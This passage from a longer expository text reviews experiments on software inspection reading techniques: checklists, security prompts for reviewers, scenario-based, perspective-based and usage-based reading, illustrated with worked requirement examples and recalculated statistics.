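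| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(Braz and colleagues print 61 percent in the bottom right cell, but their count of 28 reviewers out of 41 is 68 percent.)

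Reviewers who were asked to focus on security found 54 percent of the flaws available to them, compared with 12 percent for those who weren't asked. Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers who were asked as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. They found about four and a half times as many flaws. The checklists added no significant benefit, even though every question on the short one was relevant. Of the 41 reviewers given the short checklist, 22 still missed the logged password. Some reviewers admitted that they had read the list only after finishing the review, or hadn't considered it at all.

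The request to look for security problems is itself a prompt, much like a checklist with one item, so the result doesn't show that prompting readers is useless. The request worked because many reviewers weren't thinking about security. Several in the uninstructed group said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. Once reviewers were looking for security problems, more detailed questions helped them little. The request might also make reviewers miss other defects, such as ordinary logic errors, but the experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had tried to remove all other defects from the program.

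A checklist might work better if software took reviewers through it step by step. Researchers tested this with professional Java developers from an outsourcing company in India. Some reviewers had no aid, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had a guided version of the same list. The guided version took the reviewer through the change one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant code and displayed only the items that applied to it. The analysis included 67 developers, who each reviewed one small change with three defects and two larger changes with nine and ten defects.

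Reviewers with the guided checklist found a larger share of the defects in the small change. On one of the larger changes, the ordinary checklist was associated with a larger share of defects found and more defects found per minute. Neither checklist helped consistently, and with twelve comparisons (two checklists, three changes and two measures), a few scattered effects are weak evidence. The developers also did badly whatever aid they had. Most of them rarely reviewed code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day.

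### What the null results can rule out

As with team size, an experiment may find no significant difference only because it was too small. A 95 percent confidence interval shows which differences are reasonably compatible with the data. The intervals below are in percentage points and were calculated from the published counts. For the experiment by Braz and colleagues, they compare the 76 reviewers who had either checklist with the 41 who were only asked to focus on security.

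| Experiment | Without checklist | With checklist | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinola and Osofisan, planted errors | 46% | 33% | −12 | −20 to −4 |
| Braz and colleagues, logged password | 46% | 46% | 0 | −19 to +19 |
| Braz and colleagues, MD5 | 61% | 63% | +2 | −16 to +21 |

The data from Braz and colleagues are therefore compatible with a checklist that raises detection of the logged password from 46 to 60 percent, a worthwhile gain, and also with one that lowers it to 32 percent. Researchers would need about 390 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 46 to 56 percent. Few experiments are that large. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which also reports a controlled experiment on code review, lists experiments with 11 to 183 participants. Hatton's 308 inspections are better evidence against a large general benefit, but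 their non-significant result doesn't rule out a small one.

Most of these experiments would not have detected a benefit of 5 or 10 points, so they don't show that checklists have no effect. But they make it unlikely that a general list will greatly improve the results of people who already know what to look for. The one large gain came from drawing attention to a neglected subject, so a list is probably most useful when it covers the few things that readers in a particular organisation regularly fail to consider.

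A small benefit could still be worth having because a one-page list takes so little time to use. Suppose four readers each spend 15 minutes on the questions, and as a result their team finds 11 of a document's 20 defects instead of 10. That hour of work has found a defect that might have taken six hours to find and fix in testing. But if the list leads them to stop reading sooner, as it may have done with the students in Ibadan, they could easily find fewer defects than they would have without it.

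## Reading for one class of defect at a time

Readers who share one checklist tend to check for the same things. Defect-based reading instead gives each reader a different procedure. The organisers sort the defects they expect into classes and write a procedure for each class. Karras, Risch and Klünder (2021) explain in *Linking Use Cases and Associated Requirements* that each reader still reads the whole document but concentrates on certain aspects of it.

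Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) introduced the method and tested it in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. They called each procedure a scenario. The idea of dividing the work came from David Parnas and David Weiss, who in 1985 had criticised Fagan's method for not giving reviewers specific responsibilities or a systematic way of meeting them. Porter and his colleagues thought checklists had a similar fault, because their questions are general and don't tell the reader how to find the answers.

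### A procedure applied to a short passage

Here is an invented passage from a requirements document:

1. The controller keeps a vaccine refrigerator between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius.
2. Every 60 seconds, the sensor sends the controller the air temperature as a whole number, in tenths of a degree Celsius.
3. If the air temperature rises above 8, the controller sounds the alarm within 30 seconds.

One of the three scenarios in the 1995 experiment dealt with inconsistent data types. A short procedure of that kind might go like this:

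1. List every data item in the passage.
2. For each item, find the sentence that defines it and copy out its type, unit, range and timing. Write "missing" for anything the passage doesn't give.
3. Find every other sentence that uses the item, and write down the values, units and timing it depends on.
4. Compare the two sets of notes, and report every mismatch and every "missing".

For the air temperature, the reader's notes would look like this:

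| | Where sentence 2 defines it | Where sentence 3 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | whole number | whole number |
| Unit | tenths of a degree | not stated |
| Number that stands for 8 degrees | 80 | 8 |
| Timing | new reading every 60 seconds | alarm within 30 seconds |
| Range | missing | |

The notes show a serious defect in the units. A programmer who follows both sentences literally will compare a reading of 45, which means 4.5 degrees, with 8, and the alarm will sound in a refrigerator that is working properly. The controller also can't always sound the alarm within 30 seconds, because if the temperature passes the limit just after a reading, the next reading won't arrive for almost a minute. And because the passage gives no range, a programmer can't tell whether a reading of 900 is a temperature or a broken sensor. Each sentence makes sense by itself, so someone reading straight through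 could easily accept all three.

The same procedure would miss another defect. Sentence 1 sets a lower limit of 2 degrees, but no requirement calls for an alarm when the vaccine gets too cold. A colleague with a scenario for missing functions would find it by listing everything in sentence 1 and looking for the requirement that deals with each item.

### The experiment with graduate students

The readers were 48 graduate students on a formal methods course, 24 in the spring of 1993 and 24 in the autumn, working in teams of three. They attended two 75-minute lectures and practised on a 16-page specification for a set of elevators. Each team then inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control, which McCarthy and colleagues also used later. Some of the known defects were in the original documents, and the researchers introduced others by accident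 while adapting them.

Readers had two hours alone with each document, which works out at 12 to 16 pages an hour, and then met for up to two hours. Everyone received a classification of defects into omissions, such as a missing function, and errors of commission, such as ambiguous or inconsistent information. The rest of their instructions depended on the method:

- Ad hoc readers received nothing else and were responsible for every kind of defect.
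- Checklist readers also received a list of detailed questions, which the researchers had taken from several industrial checklists.
- Scenario readers received one of three procedures, for inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The researchers had written the procedures by working out how to answer particular checklist questions.

The scenarios covered only about half of the defects that the checklist covered, by the researchers' own estimate.

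The researchers assigned teams to methods at random, except that a team that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second. Otherwise, its members might have carried the scenario procedures over into ad hoc or checklist reading without anybody noticing. As a result, three teams performed 6 of the 11 student inspections that used scenarios. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that these three teams were unusually good, which would make the scenarios look better than they are.

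Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 developers from Lucent and published the results alongside the students' results in a 1998 article, also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The table shows the average share of known defects that teams reported after their meetings.

| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
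| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

On average, student teams using scenarios found 51 percent of the defects, and the other student teams found 35 percent. The difference was significant (p < 0.01) and similar in size on both documents. The analysis treated the 32 student inspections as independent, although only 16 teams carried them out, so the p-value is probably a little too small.

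Porter and colleagues also compared individual readers. Those with scenarios were better than the others at finding the defects their scenario targeted, and no worse at finding the rest. The team results are consistent with this. Student teams with scenarios found 57 percent of the defects in the water-level specification, and the scenarios covered only about half, so the readers must have noticed others too. The claim that they were no worse at finding the rest is less certain, because it relies on finding no difference in a small experiment, where only five or six students used each scenario on each document.

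Teams using the checklist scored lower than ad hoc teams in all four rows of the table, but the difference was not statistically significant among the students.

Meetings didn't raise the totals either. Student teams first noticed 3.9 percent of the document's known defects in the meeting, but failed to record another 7.2 percent that a member had already found. The gains were about a tenth of the defects the teams reported. The losses may be larger in industry, where the gap between reading and meeting is often a week or two, compared with a day or two in the experiment, and people have longer to forget what they meant.

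### Replications that agreed and one that did not

The professionals at Lucent took part during a training course in the autumn of 1995. Six teams each inspected both documents. Scenarios raised the average share of defects found from 21 to 38 percent, almost the same gain in percentage points as among the students, and meetings again brought no net improvement. The results differed from the students' mainly for the checklist. Professionals who used it found about 16 percent of the defects, while those reading ad hoc found about 25 percent. This time the gap was statistically significant, though each average comes from only four inspections.

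The professionals scored lower than the students with every method. They fitted the work around their jobs and controlled their own access to the documents, while the students worked in supervised two-hour sessions. In interviews, none of the professionals reported breaking the time rules. Most of each specification was also in a formal tabular notation, which was not standard in industry but would have been more familiar to students on a formal methods course.

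*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997) reports an independent replication by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, who used the original researchers' materials. They did not find the main effect, since they had no evidence that readers did better with scenarios, but they did confirm that meetings failed to raise the share of defects found. They had trouble fitting the materials to their own setting, and blamed differences in culture and skills. Such differences could matter a great deal for a method made of instructions, because a reader who is unsure of the notation can get stuck on one step, whereas an ad hoc reader can skip a difficult table and look elsewhere.

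Porter later summarised this work on a University of Maryland page, where he listed Fusaro's group among four whose studies were consistent with the original findings. For meetings that is right, but for scenarios it isn't. (The page also gives the number of professionals as 21 instead of 18.)

A failed replication is weaker evidence against scenarios than it may seem, because teams vary so much. Scores of student teams using the same method on the same document had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation, an exact repeat with only 12 inspections, as many as the professionals carried out, could easily show an advantage for scenarios of anywhere from 2 to 29 points. It would miss statistical significance about one time in four even if the true advantage were 15 points. *The role and value of replication in empirical software engineering results* describes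 the same problem across the field. The range of results to be expected from a replication was surprisingly wide, so it is often unclear whether a new result confirms the old one. The article recommends combining experiments in a meta-analysis instead. Hayes (1999) had made a similar case in *Research synthesis in software engineering*, urging researchers to look at the size of an effect as well as its significance.

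### Where the gain comes from

Unlike the other readers, scenario readers had both separate responsibilities and a procedure for meeting them. No team had one without the other, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered.

Dividing the work reduces the overlap between readers' lists, but that can't be the whole explanation. Readers who concentrate on one class of defect for two hours should find more of that class and fewer of the others, yet the scenario readers apparently found no fewer of the others. They must have used the time better or looked harder.

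A narrow assignment may be enough to produce that effect without any procedure. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to focus on security produced the whole gain, and checklists added nothing significant. This suggests that the separate responsibilities probably contributed more to the scenarios' success than the wording of the steps. But the security flaws used in that experiment were easy to recognise for anyone who was thinking about security and had the right knowledge. A reader looking for a mismatch between two sentences ten pages apart can still miss it without taking notes, so the steps may well be essential for defects of that kind. Researchers could test this by giving three readers a third of the checklist each, with no procedures, and comparing them with a scenario team.

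The gain also depends on how well the procedures match the defects in the document. Porter and Votta described scenarios that covered about half of the defects. If the students' gain came entirely from that half, teams must have gone from finding 35 percent of those defects to finding 67 percent. On a document where scenarios covered only a fifth of the defects, the same 32-point improvement would raise the overall detection rate by about 6 points, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect.

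The researchers derived the procedures from industrial checklists and didn't plant defects to suit their scenarios. But they wrote both the scenarios and the list of known defects used to score the teams. If they were especially alert to inconsistent data types, for example, they would have listed more of those defects and also written a good procedure for finding them. A real defect of a kind they overlooked would not have counted if a reader found it. The formal notation may also have helped, since a table with a column for units is much easier to check step by step than a paragraph of prose.

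An organisation using defect-based reading has to predict which defects its documents will contain. Porter and Votta expected organisations to need scenarios developed for their own setting, but had not yet worked out a method for developing them. As with checklists, inspection records are a better guide if they include the defects that testers and users found later. Even with good records, some classes of defect will have no scenario, as was true of more than half of the defects in these experiments. A team could cover those by adding a reader who has no scenario.

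## Reading from the perspective of a user, designer or tester

Defect-based reading depends on predicting the kinds of defect a document will contain. It is usually easier to identify who will use the document, which is where perspective-based reading starts. A designer will turn a set of requirements into a design, a tester will turn it into tests, and users will use the resulting system. Each inspector takes the role of one of these people and builds a rough version of what that person would need. Anything that stops the inspector from building it is probably a defect.

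Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, introduced the method in 1996 for requirements documents at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In their version the user outlines a manual, the designer sketches a high-level design, and the tester makes up tests for every requirement. Each of them answers a short list of questions along the way. The tester's five questions are, in paraphrase:

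- Does the requirement give enough information to write a reasonable test?
- Would a similar test for another requirement give a contradictory result?
- Will the test produce the right value in the right units?
- Could the programmer read the requirement in another way, and would that change the test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given the general description of the system?

### One requirement, three readers

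Here is an invented requirement for a library's computer system: "The system charges a member 20 cents for each day a book is late, and a member who owes more than 5 euros cannot borrow."

The user starts writing a manual page called "If your book is late". The page has to tell members how to find out what they owe and how to pay it, but the requirement covers neither. Under the requirement as written, a member who owes more than 5 euros can never borrow again.

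The designer sketches a record for each loan and a running total for each member, then has to decide when the system adds the charge, because the requirement allows two options. If the system adds it every night, a member with a very late book soon loses the right to borrow. If it waits until the book comes back, a member can keep a book for a year, owe nothing and go on borrowing.

The tester writes down inputs and expected results. The fine for a book 25 days late is exactly 5 euros, so the member can still borrow, but at 26 days the member can't. Then the tester tries a book due on Saturday and returned on Monday to a library that is closed on Sundays. The fine could be 20 or 40 cents, because the requirement doesn't specify whether Sunday counts.

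All three would also notice that the requirement doesn't specify how long a loan lasts, since none of them can finish without a due date. Each would find two defects, and together they would find four. Three people who had simply read the sentence might well have all reported the missing loan period and nothing else.

### When specialising pays

Basili and his co-authors expected a team whose members have different roles to find more distinct defects, once their lists are pooled, than a team whose members all read in their usual way. The team can gain even if an individual reader finds fewer defects than before, depending on how much readers gain in their own area and lose elsewhere.

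Suppose a document contains equal numbers of three classes of defect, and a team has three readers who work independently. The formula for pooled detection gives these results:

| Team of three | Each finds of own class | Each finds of other classes | Average reader finds | Team finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 40% | 40% | 40% | 78% |
| Strong specialists | 70% | 20% | 37% | 81% |
| Weaker specialists | 60% | 15% | 30% | 71% |
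| Mild specialists | 60% | 30% | 40% | 80% |

Together, the strong specialists miss a given defect with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.19, so they find 81 percent. That is more than the generalists find as a team, although each specialist alone finds slightly less than a generalist. The weaker specialists find 7 points less than the generalists, because their gain in one class doesn't make up for their losses in the other two. If each specialist finds 70 percent of one class, the team does better than the generalists as long as each also finds more than about 15 percent of the other classes. If each finds only 60 percent of one class, that threshold rises to 27 percent.

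Even when specialising does not lower the readers' average performance, as with the mild specialists, the team gains only 2 points. Overlap between readers wastes less effort than one might think when each reader misses most of the defects.

The calculation also assumes that every defect falls within one of the three perspectives. If a quarter of the defects fall outside all three, the strong specialists find only 49 percent of those and 73 percent overall, against 78 percent for the generalists. With these numbers, the specialists lose their advantage once about 8 percent of the defects fall outside the perspectives. A user, a designer and a tester who are all thinking about whether the functions work could easily miss performance and security defects, for example.

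Holding a meeting afterwards is also riskier for specialists. Meetings are most likely to drop defects that only one person listed, and these make up about two thirds of the defects that the strong specialists find, compared with 55 percent for the generalists.

### The NASA experiment

Basili and his co-authors ran the experiment with professional developers who volunteered, 12 in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995. Each developer reviewed four requirements documents. The two "generic" ones were a 17-page document for a cash machine, with 29 planted defects, and a 16-page document for a parking garage, with 27. The other two came from NASA's flight dynamics work and had 15 planted defects each. These were 27 pages long in the pilot, and the researchers shortened them for the 1995 run because developers had found them too long for one session.

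On Monday, everyone reviewed one document of each kind with NASA's usual technique, a set of concerns that reviewers had built up over the years. On Wednesday, each person learned one of the three perspectives and used it on the other two documents.

The researchers couldn't borrow enough developers to form real teams, so they calculated what teams would have found by pooling individual readers' lists of defects. For the usual technique they averaged over every possible group of three readers, and for perspective-based reading over every group with one user, one designer and one tester. To test the difference, they recalculated it for every possible way of dividing people between the two halves of the experiment and ranked the real arrangement among the results. For the generic documents in the pilot, the real arrangement ranked 61st of 924, a p-value of 0.066.

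The table shows the average share of defects found with the usual technique (before the arrow) and with perspective-based reading (after the arrow). The last column isn't in the original article.

| Run and documents | One reader | Simulated team of three | p-value for teams | Team gain beyond what individual scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 21% → 25% | 44% → 53% | 0.066 | 0.8 points |
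| 1994, NASA | 14% → 13% | 30% → 31% | 0.43 | 1.6 points |
| 1995, generic | 25% → 32% | 48% → 62% | 0.0007 | 2.7 points |
| 1995, NASA | 47% → 51% | 79% → 85% | 0.039 | 2.9 points |

Perspectives raised the team's score in all four comparisons, and the 1995 gains were statistically significant on both kinds of document. But a team also does better if each member finds more, whether or not they find different things. In 1995, individual scores on the generic documents rose from 24.6 to 32.1 percent. From those scores, the pooling formula predicts that teams of three would gain 11.5 points with no change in how much their lists overlap. The simulated teams gained 14.2 points, so the division of labour added roughly 2.7. The formula assumes that all readers and all defects are alike, so the last column is only approximate, but it is small in every row. On the generic documents, where the gains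 were largest, most of the improvement came from readers doing better individually.

That surprised the researchers, who had expected the benefit to appear at the team level. One developer's comment suggests a reason: "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" People may read better when they have a single job and something to build.

Practice may also have contributed to the gains. Everybody used their usual technique on the Monday and a perspective on similar documents on the Wednesday, and no control group kept to the usual technique on both days. Basili and his colleagues rejected a control group partly because its members would have given up two days without learning anything. Tiredness complicates the comparison further. Readers inspected the generic document second on the Monday and first on the Wednesday, so they were fresher when they used a perspective. The order was reversed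 for the NASA documents, and the gains were smaller.

In 2015, Jones reanalysed the data from *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* in a post of the same name on his blog, Shape of Code. He fitted a regression model that allowed for each person having reviewed several documents. The kind of document and its place in the day predicted the share of defects a person found, which was higher for the first document of the day. The reading technique made no noticeable difference.

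This reanalysis weakens the case for perspectives but does not settle the question. Everyone who read a generic document first or a NASA document second used a perspective, so a model that lets the effect of order differ between the two kinds of document cannot be used to estimate a separate effect of technique. The published averages for 1995 fit a simple order effect badly. With both kinds of document weighted equally, individuals found 42 percent of defects with perspectives and 36 percent without, compared with 40 percent in the day's first document and 38 percent in the second. Jones also modelled individuals, whereas the claim is about teams.

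### Whether the perspectives find different defects

A more direct test is to give every reader a perspective and see whether users, designers and testers find different defects. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports such a test with 30 fourth-year students at Lund University in Sweden, using the cash-machine and parking-garage documents from the NASA experiment. Ten students took each perspective, and each student read one document. Users wrote use cases, step-by-step accounts of someone using the system. Designers drew up a structured analysis, and testers divided the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike.

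Students using the three perspectives didn't differ significantly in the share of defects they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones they found. The students found 24 defects in each document, and 10 of those were found by at least one student from every perspective. Regnell and colleagues concluded that combining perspectives may not cover more than using a single one.

They also simulated the experiment to see whether 30 students were enough. In the simulation, each perspective had a high chance of finding one third of the defects and a low chance of finding the rest, and the test reliably detected this difference once it exceeded about 30 percentage points. They called that a relatively small difference, but it isn't small for readers who found only 25 percent of the defects on average. At that average, a 30-point gap means finding 45 percent of the defects a perspective targets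 and 15 percent of the others, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but milder specialisation.

Milder specialisation would hardly matter, though. If three readers each find 45 percent of the defects in their own perspective and 15 percent of the others, together they find 60 percent of all defects. Three generalists who each find 25 percent together find 58 percent. The experiment couldn't detect specialisation much weaker than in this example.

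Regnell and his co-authors didn't calculate team scores, but these can be calculated from their published list of which student found which defect. The table shows averages over every possible team of three on each document.

| Document | One reader from each perspective | Three readers with the same perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Parking garage | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| Cash machine | 53.1% | 51.8% |

Mixing the perspectives added nothing to a team's score on one document and about a point on the other. The second row leaves out one student, whose 13 defects are missing from the published list for the cash machine. These figures agree with the small remainder in the NASA data, and together they suggest that dividing the work by perspective, at least among these three, adds between 0 and 3 points to a team's score.

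An earlier student experiment at Kaiserslautern in Germany had similar results. According to the summary by Regnell and colleagues, readers assigned a perspective did better than ad hoc readers, both individually and in simulated teams, but readers with different perspectives didn't differ significantly in how well they detected five classes of defect. One likely reason is that many defects in a requirements document, especially omissions such as the missing loan period in the library example, hinder anyone who tries to build something from it.

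In the tests so far, more detailed instructions haven't sharpened the difference either. In an experiment with 48 students in Trondheim, Norway, half the readers received fuller guidance on the method. They took longer, reported fewer possible defects and didn't find a larger share of the real ones. In a 1998 experiment with 66 students at the University of Maryland, readers with perspectives found more defects than ad hoc readers but were less productive. Building a design or a set of tests takes time, and an organisation recovers some of it only if the designer or tester can use the result afterwards.

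### Programmers at Bosch

The experiments with NASA's developers and the Kaiserslautern students compared perspective-based reading with less structured reading. The more demanding comparison is with a checklist, which takes less effort to write and is easier to use. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) made this comparison in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, as part of a training course on code inspection.

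The researchers wrote a procedure for each of two perspectives, code analyst and tester. The writer of a procedure identifies who has an interest in the document and what each of them needs from it, gives step-by-step instructions for extracting that information, and then adds questions that a reader can answer from the notes made so far. At Bosch, the code analyst described what each function did and compared the description with the specification. The tester made up test cases, traced them through the code by hand and compared the results with the specification. Readers handed in their notes, so the researchers could check that they had followed the method.

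The researchers ran the study three times in 1998, with 20 developers each time. Every developer inspected one module of C code with a 27-question checklist and another with one of the perspectives. Half of them used the checklist first, which removes the order problem in the NASA design. The modules were between 375 and 915 lines long and had 8 to 16 known defects each, most of which an experienced Bosch developer had planted. The developers then met in two-person teams of one analyst and one tester, but the scores exclude defects first found in these meetings.

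| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of defects found by teams with perspectives | 13 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Minutes each person read, checklist | 115 | 119 | 168 |
| Minutes each person read, perspective | 146 | 133 | 151 |
| Working minutes saved per defect, including the meeting | 18 | 24 | 7 |

(The first and last rows come from multiplying the published effect sizes by the standard deviations.)

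In the third study, the perspective readers spent about 10 percent less time and had the largest advantage, so extra time alone doesn't explain the gain. Teams found between 58 and 78 percent of the defects on average, so an advantage of 12 percentage points meant finding one or two more defects per module.

Laitenberger and colleagues combined the three studies and reported an average effect size of 1.08, meaning that the teams' advantage was slightly larger than one standard deviation, which is large by the usual convention. They had adjusted the standard deviation downwards because each team produced both scores. With the ordinary standard deviation, the average is about 0.76, which is still substantial. The review by Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019), *Meta-analysis for families of experiments in software engineering*, started from concerns that others had raised about how researchers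 analyse and combine experiments in which everybody uses both methods in turn.

When asked which technique was easiest to use, 57 percent of the developers chose the checklist, 18 percent chose a perspective and 22 percent chose their usual method. Ease of use matters outside an experiment, where nobody collects the notes and a busy reader can go back to the easier method.

Both members of a checklist team used the same generic checklist, while each member of a perspective-based team had a different role and procedure. The study therefore can't show whether two different checklists would have eliminated the difference in results. The checklist was also new to its users and wasn't based on Bosch's records of past defects, though the two perspective-based procedures weren't tailored to Bosch's products either.

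### Design diagrams and the Brazilian replications

The largest reported advantage comes from a smaller experiment in which 18 practitioners inspected UML design documents in teams (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999, *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*). Teams using perspectives found 58 percent of the defects on average, 41 percent more than teams using checklists, and spent 56 minutes per defect, which was 58 percent less. These figures imply that the checklist teams found roughly 41 percent of the defects and spent more than two hours on each.

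The two improvements imply that the perspective teams spent about 40 percent less time in total, since 1.41 × 0.42 is 0.59. At Bosch the two methods took similar amounts of time. A UML design consists of several kinds of diagram, and a reader with one perspective can presumably skip some of them, while a reader with a checklist must read everything. If so, perspectives may suit documents with separate parts better than documents that everyone must read from start to finish.

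Results on requirements documents are less favourable. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, repeated the NASA experiment with undergraduates at two Brazilian universities, comparing the perspectives with a checklist instead of the usual technique. As at NASA, everyone used the perspectives second, so any benefit of practice favoured the perspectives. On one of the two documents, readers with perspectives did better in both replications. On the other, the results differed between replications, and in the first, with 18 students, the checklist readers found a larger share of the defects.

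The documents again described a cash machine and a parking garage, but the master lists of defects had grown because readers kept reporting things that later researchers accepted as defects. Basili and his co-authors counted 29 defects in the cash machine document and 27 in the parking garage document, Regnell and his colleagues 29 and 30, and Fabbri and colleagues 37 and 32. The same reader could score quite differently depending on which list was used, so comparing percentages across these experiments is risky, even though the documents look identical.

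### Who ran the experiments

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis of team effectiveness and found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, teams using perspective-based reading did better than teams reading ad hoc but worse than teams using checklists. That is a poor result for the method, because checklists seem to add little to ad hoc reading in other experiments. It also contrasts with the results for code at Bosch and for UML designs.

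Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, meaning that the results depended on who had carried out the experiment. This is easy to believe, because two of Basili's 1996 co-authors worked on favourable studies. Oliver Laitenberger worked on the Kaiserslautern, Bosch and UML experiments, and Forrest Shull ran the 1998 experiment at Maryland. The Lund researchers, who questioned whether the perspectives differ at all, had no part in inventing the method. But Basili and Shull also helped report the mixed Brazilian results, and Ciolkowski's finding went against the favourable Kaiserslautern experiment that he had led.

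This kind of bias can arise without dishonesty. The researchers wrote the procedures and trained the readers in both methods, and it is hard to teach a checklist with the same conviction as a technique one has spent years developing. When readers reported defects that weren't on the list, the researchers also decided which ones were real. In the NASA experiment, two people scored every report without knowing which technique the reader had used, which guards against bias in the scoring but not in the training.

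A more charitable explanation is that people who know the method well write better procedures and teach them better. In that case the advantage is real but depends on skills that most organisations would have to acquire. Either way, a company that writes its own procedures and trains its own readers should probably expect less than the 9 to 15 points that teams gained at Bosch.

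## Reading in the order of what matters to users

Most experiments on reading instructions count a misnamed signal and a login that doesn't work as one defect each. Usage-based reading instead aims to find the most serious defects in the time allowed, even if the reader misses more of the others. Users, or people who represent them, rank the system's use cases by importance. Each reader follows the most important use case through the document, then the next, and stops when time runs out.

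Two students at Lund University, Olofsson and Wennberg, proposed the idea in a master's thesis in 1996, and researchers there developed it. In *Prioritized use cases as a vehicle for software inspections*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin (2003) trace it partly to operational profile testing, in which testers concentrate on what users do most often.

Suppose a document contains 10 serious, 10 moderate and 10 minor defects, and each one left in costs 10 hours, 3 hours or half an hour respectively. Two readers each find 8:

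| | Serious | Moderate | Minor | Total | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 18.5 |
| Reader B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 56.5 |

Both readers have an effectiveness of 27 percent, but reader B saved three times as many hours. Someone who found two serious defects and nothing else would also have saved more hours than reader A.

### Ranking the use cases

The Lund researchers ranked their use cases with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items in pairs and judge how many times as important one is as the other. For a taxi company's system, someone might judge receiving an order to be 3 times as important as calling the operator and 4 times as important as logging out, and calling the operator to be twice as important as logging out. These judgments don't quite agree, since the first and last imply that receiving an order is 6 times as important as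 logging out, not 4. The method averages out such inconsistencies and gives weights of about 62 percent to receiving an order, 24 percent to calling the operator and 14 percent to logging out.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of use cases. The Lund taxi system had 24 use cases, which make 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. At a minute each, the comparisons take more than four and a half hours, although one ranking can serve several readers and several documents.

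In rank-based reading, readers take the use cases in ranked order. In time-controlled reading, each use case also has a time budget, normally longer for those near the top, so that nobody spends the whole session on the first few. With the weights above and 100 minutes, a moderator might allow 62 minutes for receiving an order, 24 for calling the operator and 14 for logging out.

### One use case, traced through a design

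Readers first skim the design, the use cases and the requirements. They then follow the highest-priority use case through the design step by step, using the requirements to determine how the system should behave.

Rainer and Pedersen (2004), in *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s usage-based reading experiment*, print one of the Lund use cases, in which a driver takes a customer to an address. Here is an invented design for that part of the system:

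1. When the driver accepts an order, the taxi's status becomes "Waiting for customer".
2. When the driver starts the meter, the status becomes "Driving".
3. When the driver enters the arrival zone, the taxi sends the zone to the central office and the status becomes "Soon available".
4. When the driver ends a trip, the status changes from "Soon available" to "Available" and the taxi sends its position.

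The reader's notes might look like this:

| Use case | Design | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver accepts the order and waits | Sentence 1 | None |
| Driver starts the meter | Sentence 2 | None |
| Driver sends the arrival zone and time | Sentence 3 sends only the zone | Time is missing |
| Driver charges the customer and becomes available | Sentence 4 | None |
| Variant: the customer never appears | No change from "Waiting for customer" to "Available" | Taxi can't take new orders |
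| Variant: the driver skips "Soon available" | No change from "Driving" to "Available" | Taxi can't take new orders |

The last two defects are serious, and a person reading only the design could easily miss them because all four sentences are plausible.

The method depends on readers going back and forth between the two documents, which they may not do unprompted. Karras and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people reading a use case and its related requirements. Most often, people read one and then the other. Only links placed inside the fields of the use case made them move between the two significantly more. The participants weren't inspecting a design, but an inspection team could reasonably ask for notes like those in the table.

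### Ranked use cases against unranked ones and checklists

In the first experiment, reported in *Usage-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Regnell (2002) tested the effect of ranking with 27 bachelor's students. One group had the use cases in ranked order and the other had them in random order. The group with the ranked list was better at finding the most critical defects. Since both groups worked from use cases, this is the most direct evidence that the order matters.

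For the comparison with checklists, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, in *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, recruited 23 fourth-year master's students at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden. The researchers divided them by experience and then assigned them at random, 11 to ranked use cases and 12 to an 18-item checklist. Everyone had up to 2 hours and 45 minutes to inspect the design of the taxi system, which had 38 known defects. Three people had sorted these beforehand by their importance to users:

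- Class A defects affect functions that are important and often used. The operator can't log in, for example.
- Class B defects affect functions that are important but rarely used, or less important but often used. The operator can't log out, for example.
- Class C defects affect functions that don't matter much to users.

The table shows the share of defects that the average reader found, calculated by combining the published comparison with the averages per reader in Rainer and Pedersen's report.

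| Class | Defects present | Ranked use cases | Checklist | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 43% | 24% | 0.036 |
| B | 14 | 31% | 24% | 0.18 |
| C | 11 | 18% | 30% | 0.15 |
| All | 38 | 31% | 26% | 0.10 |

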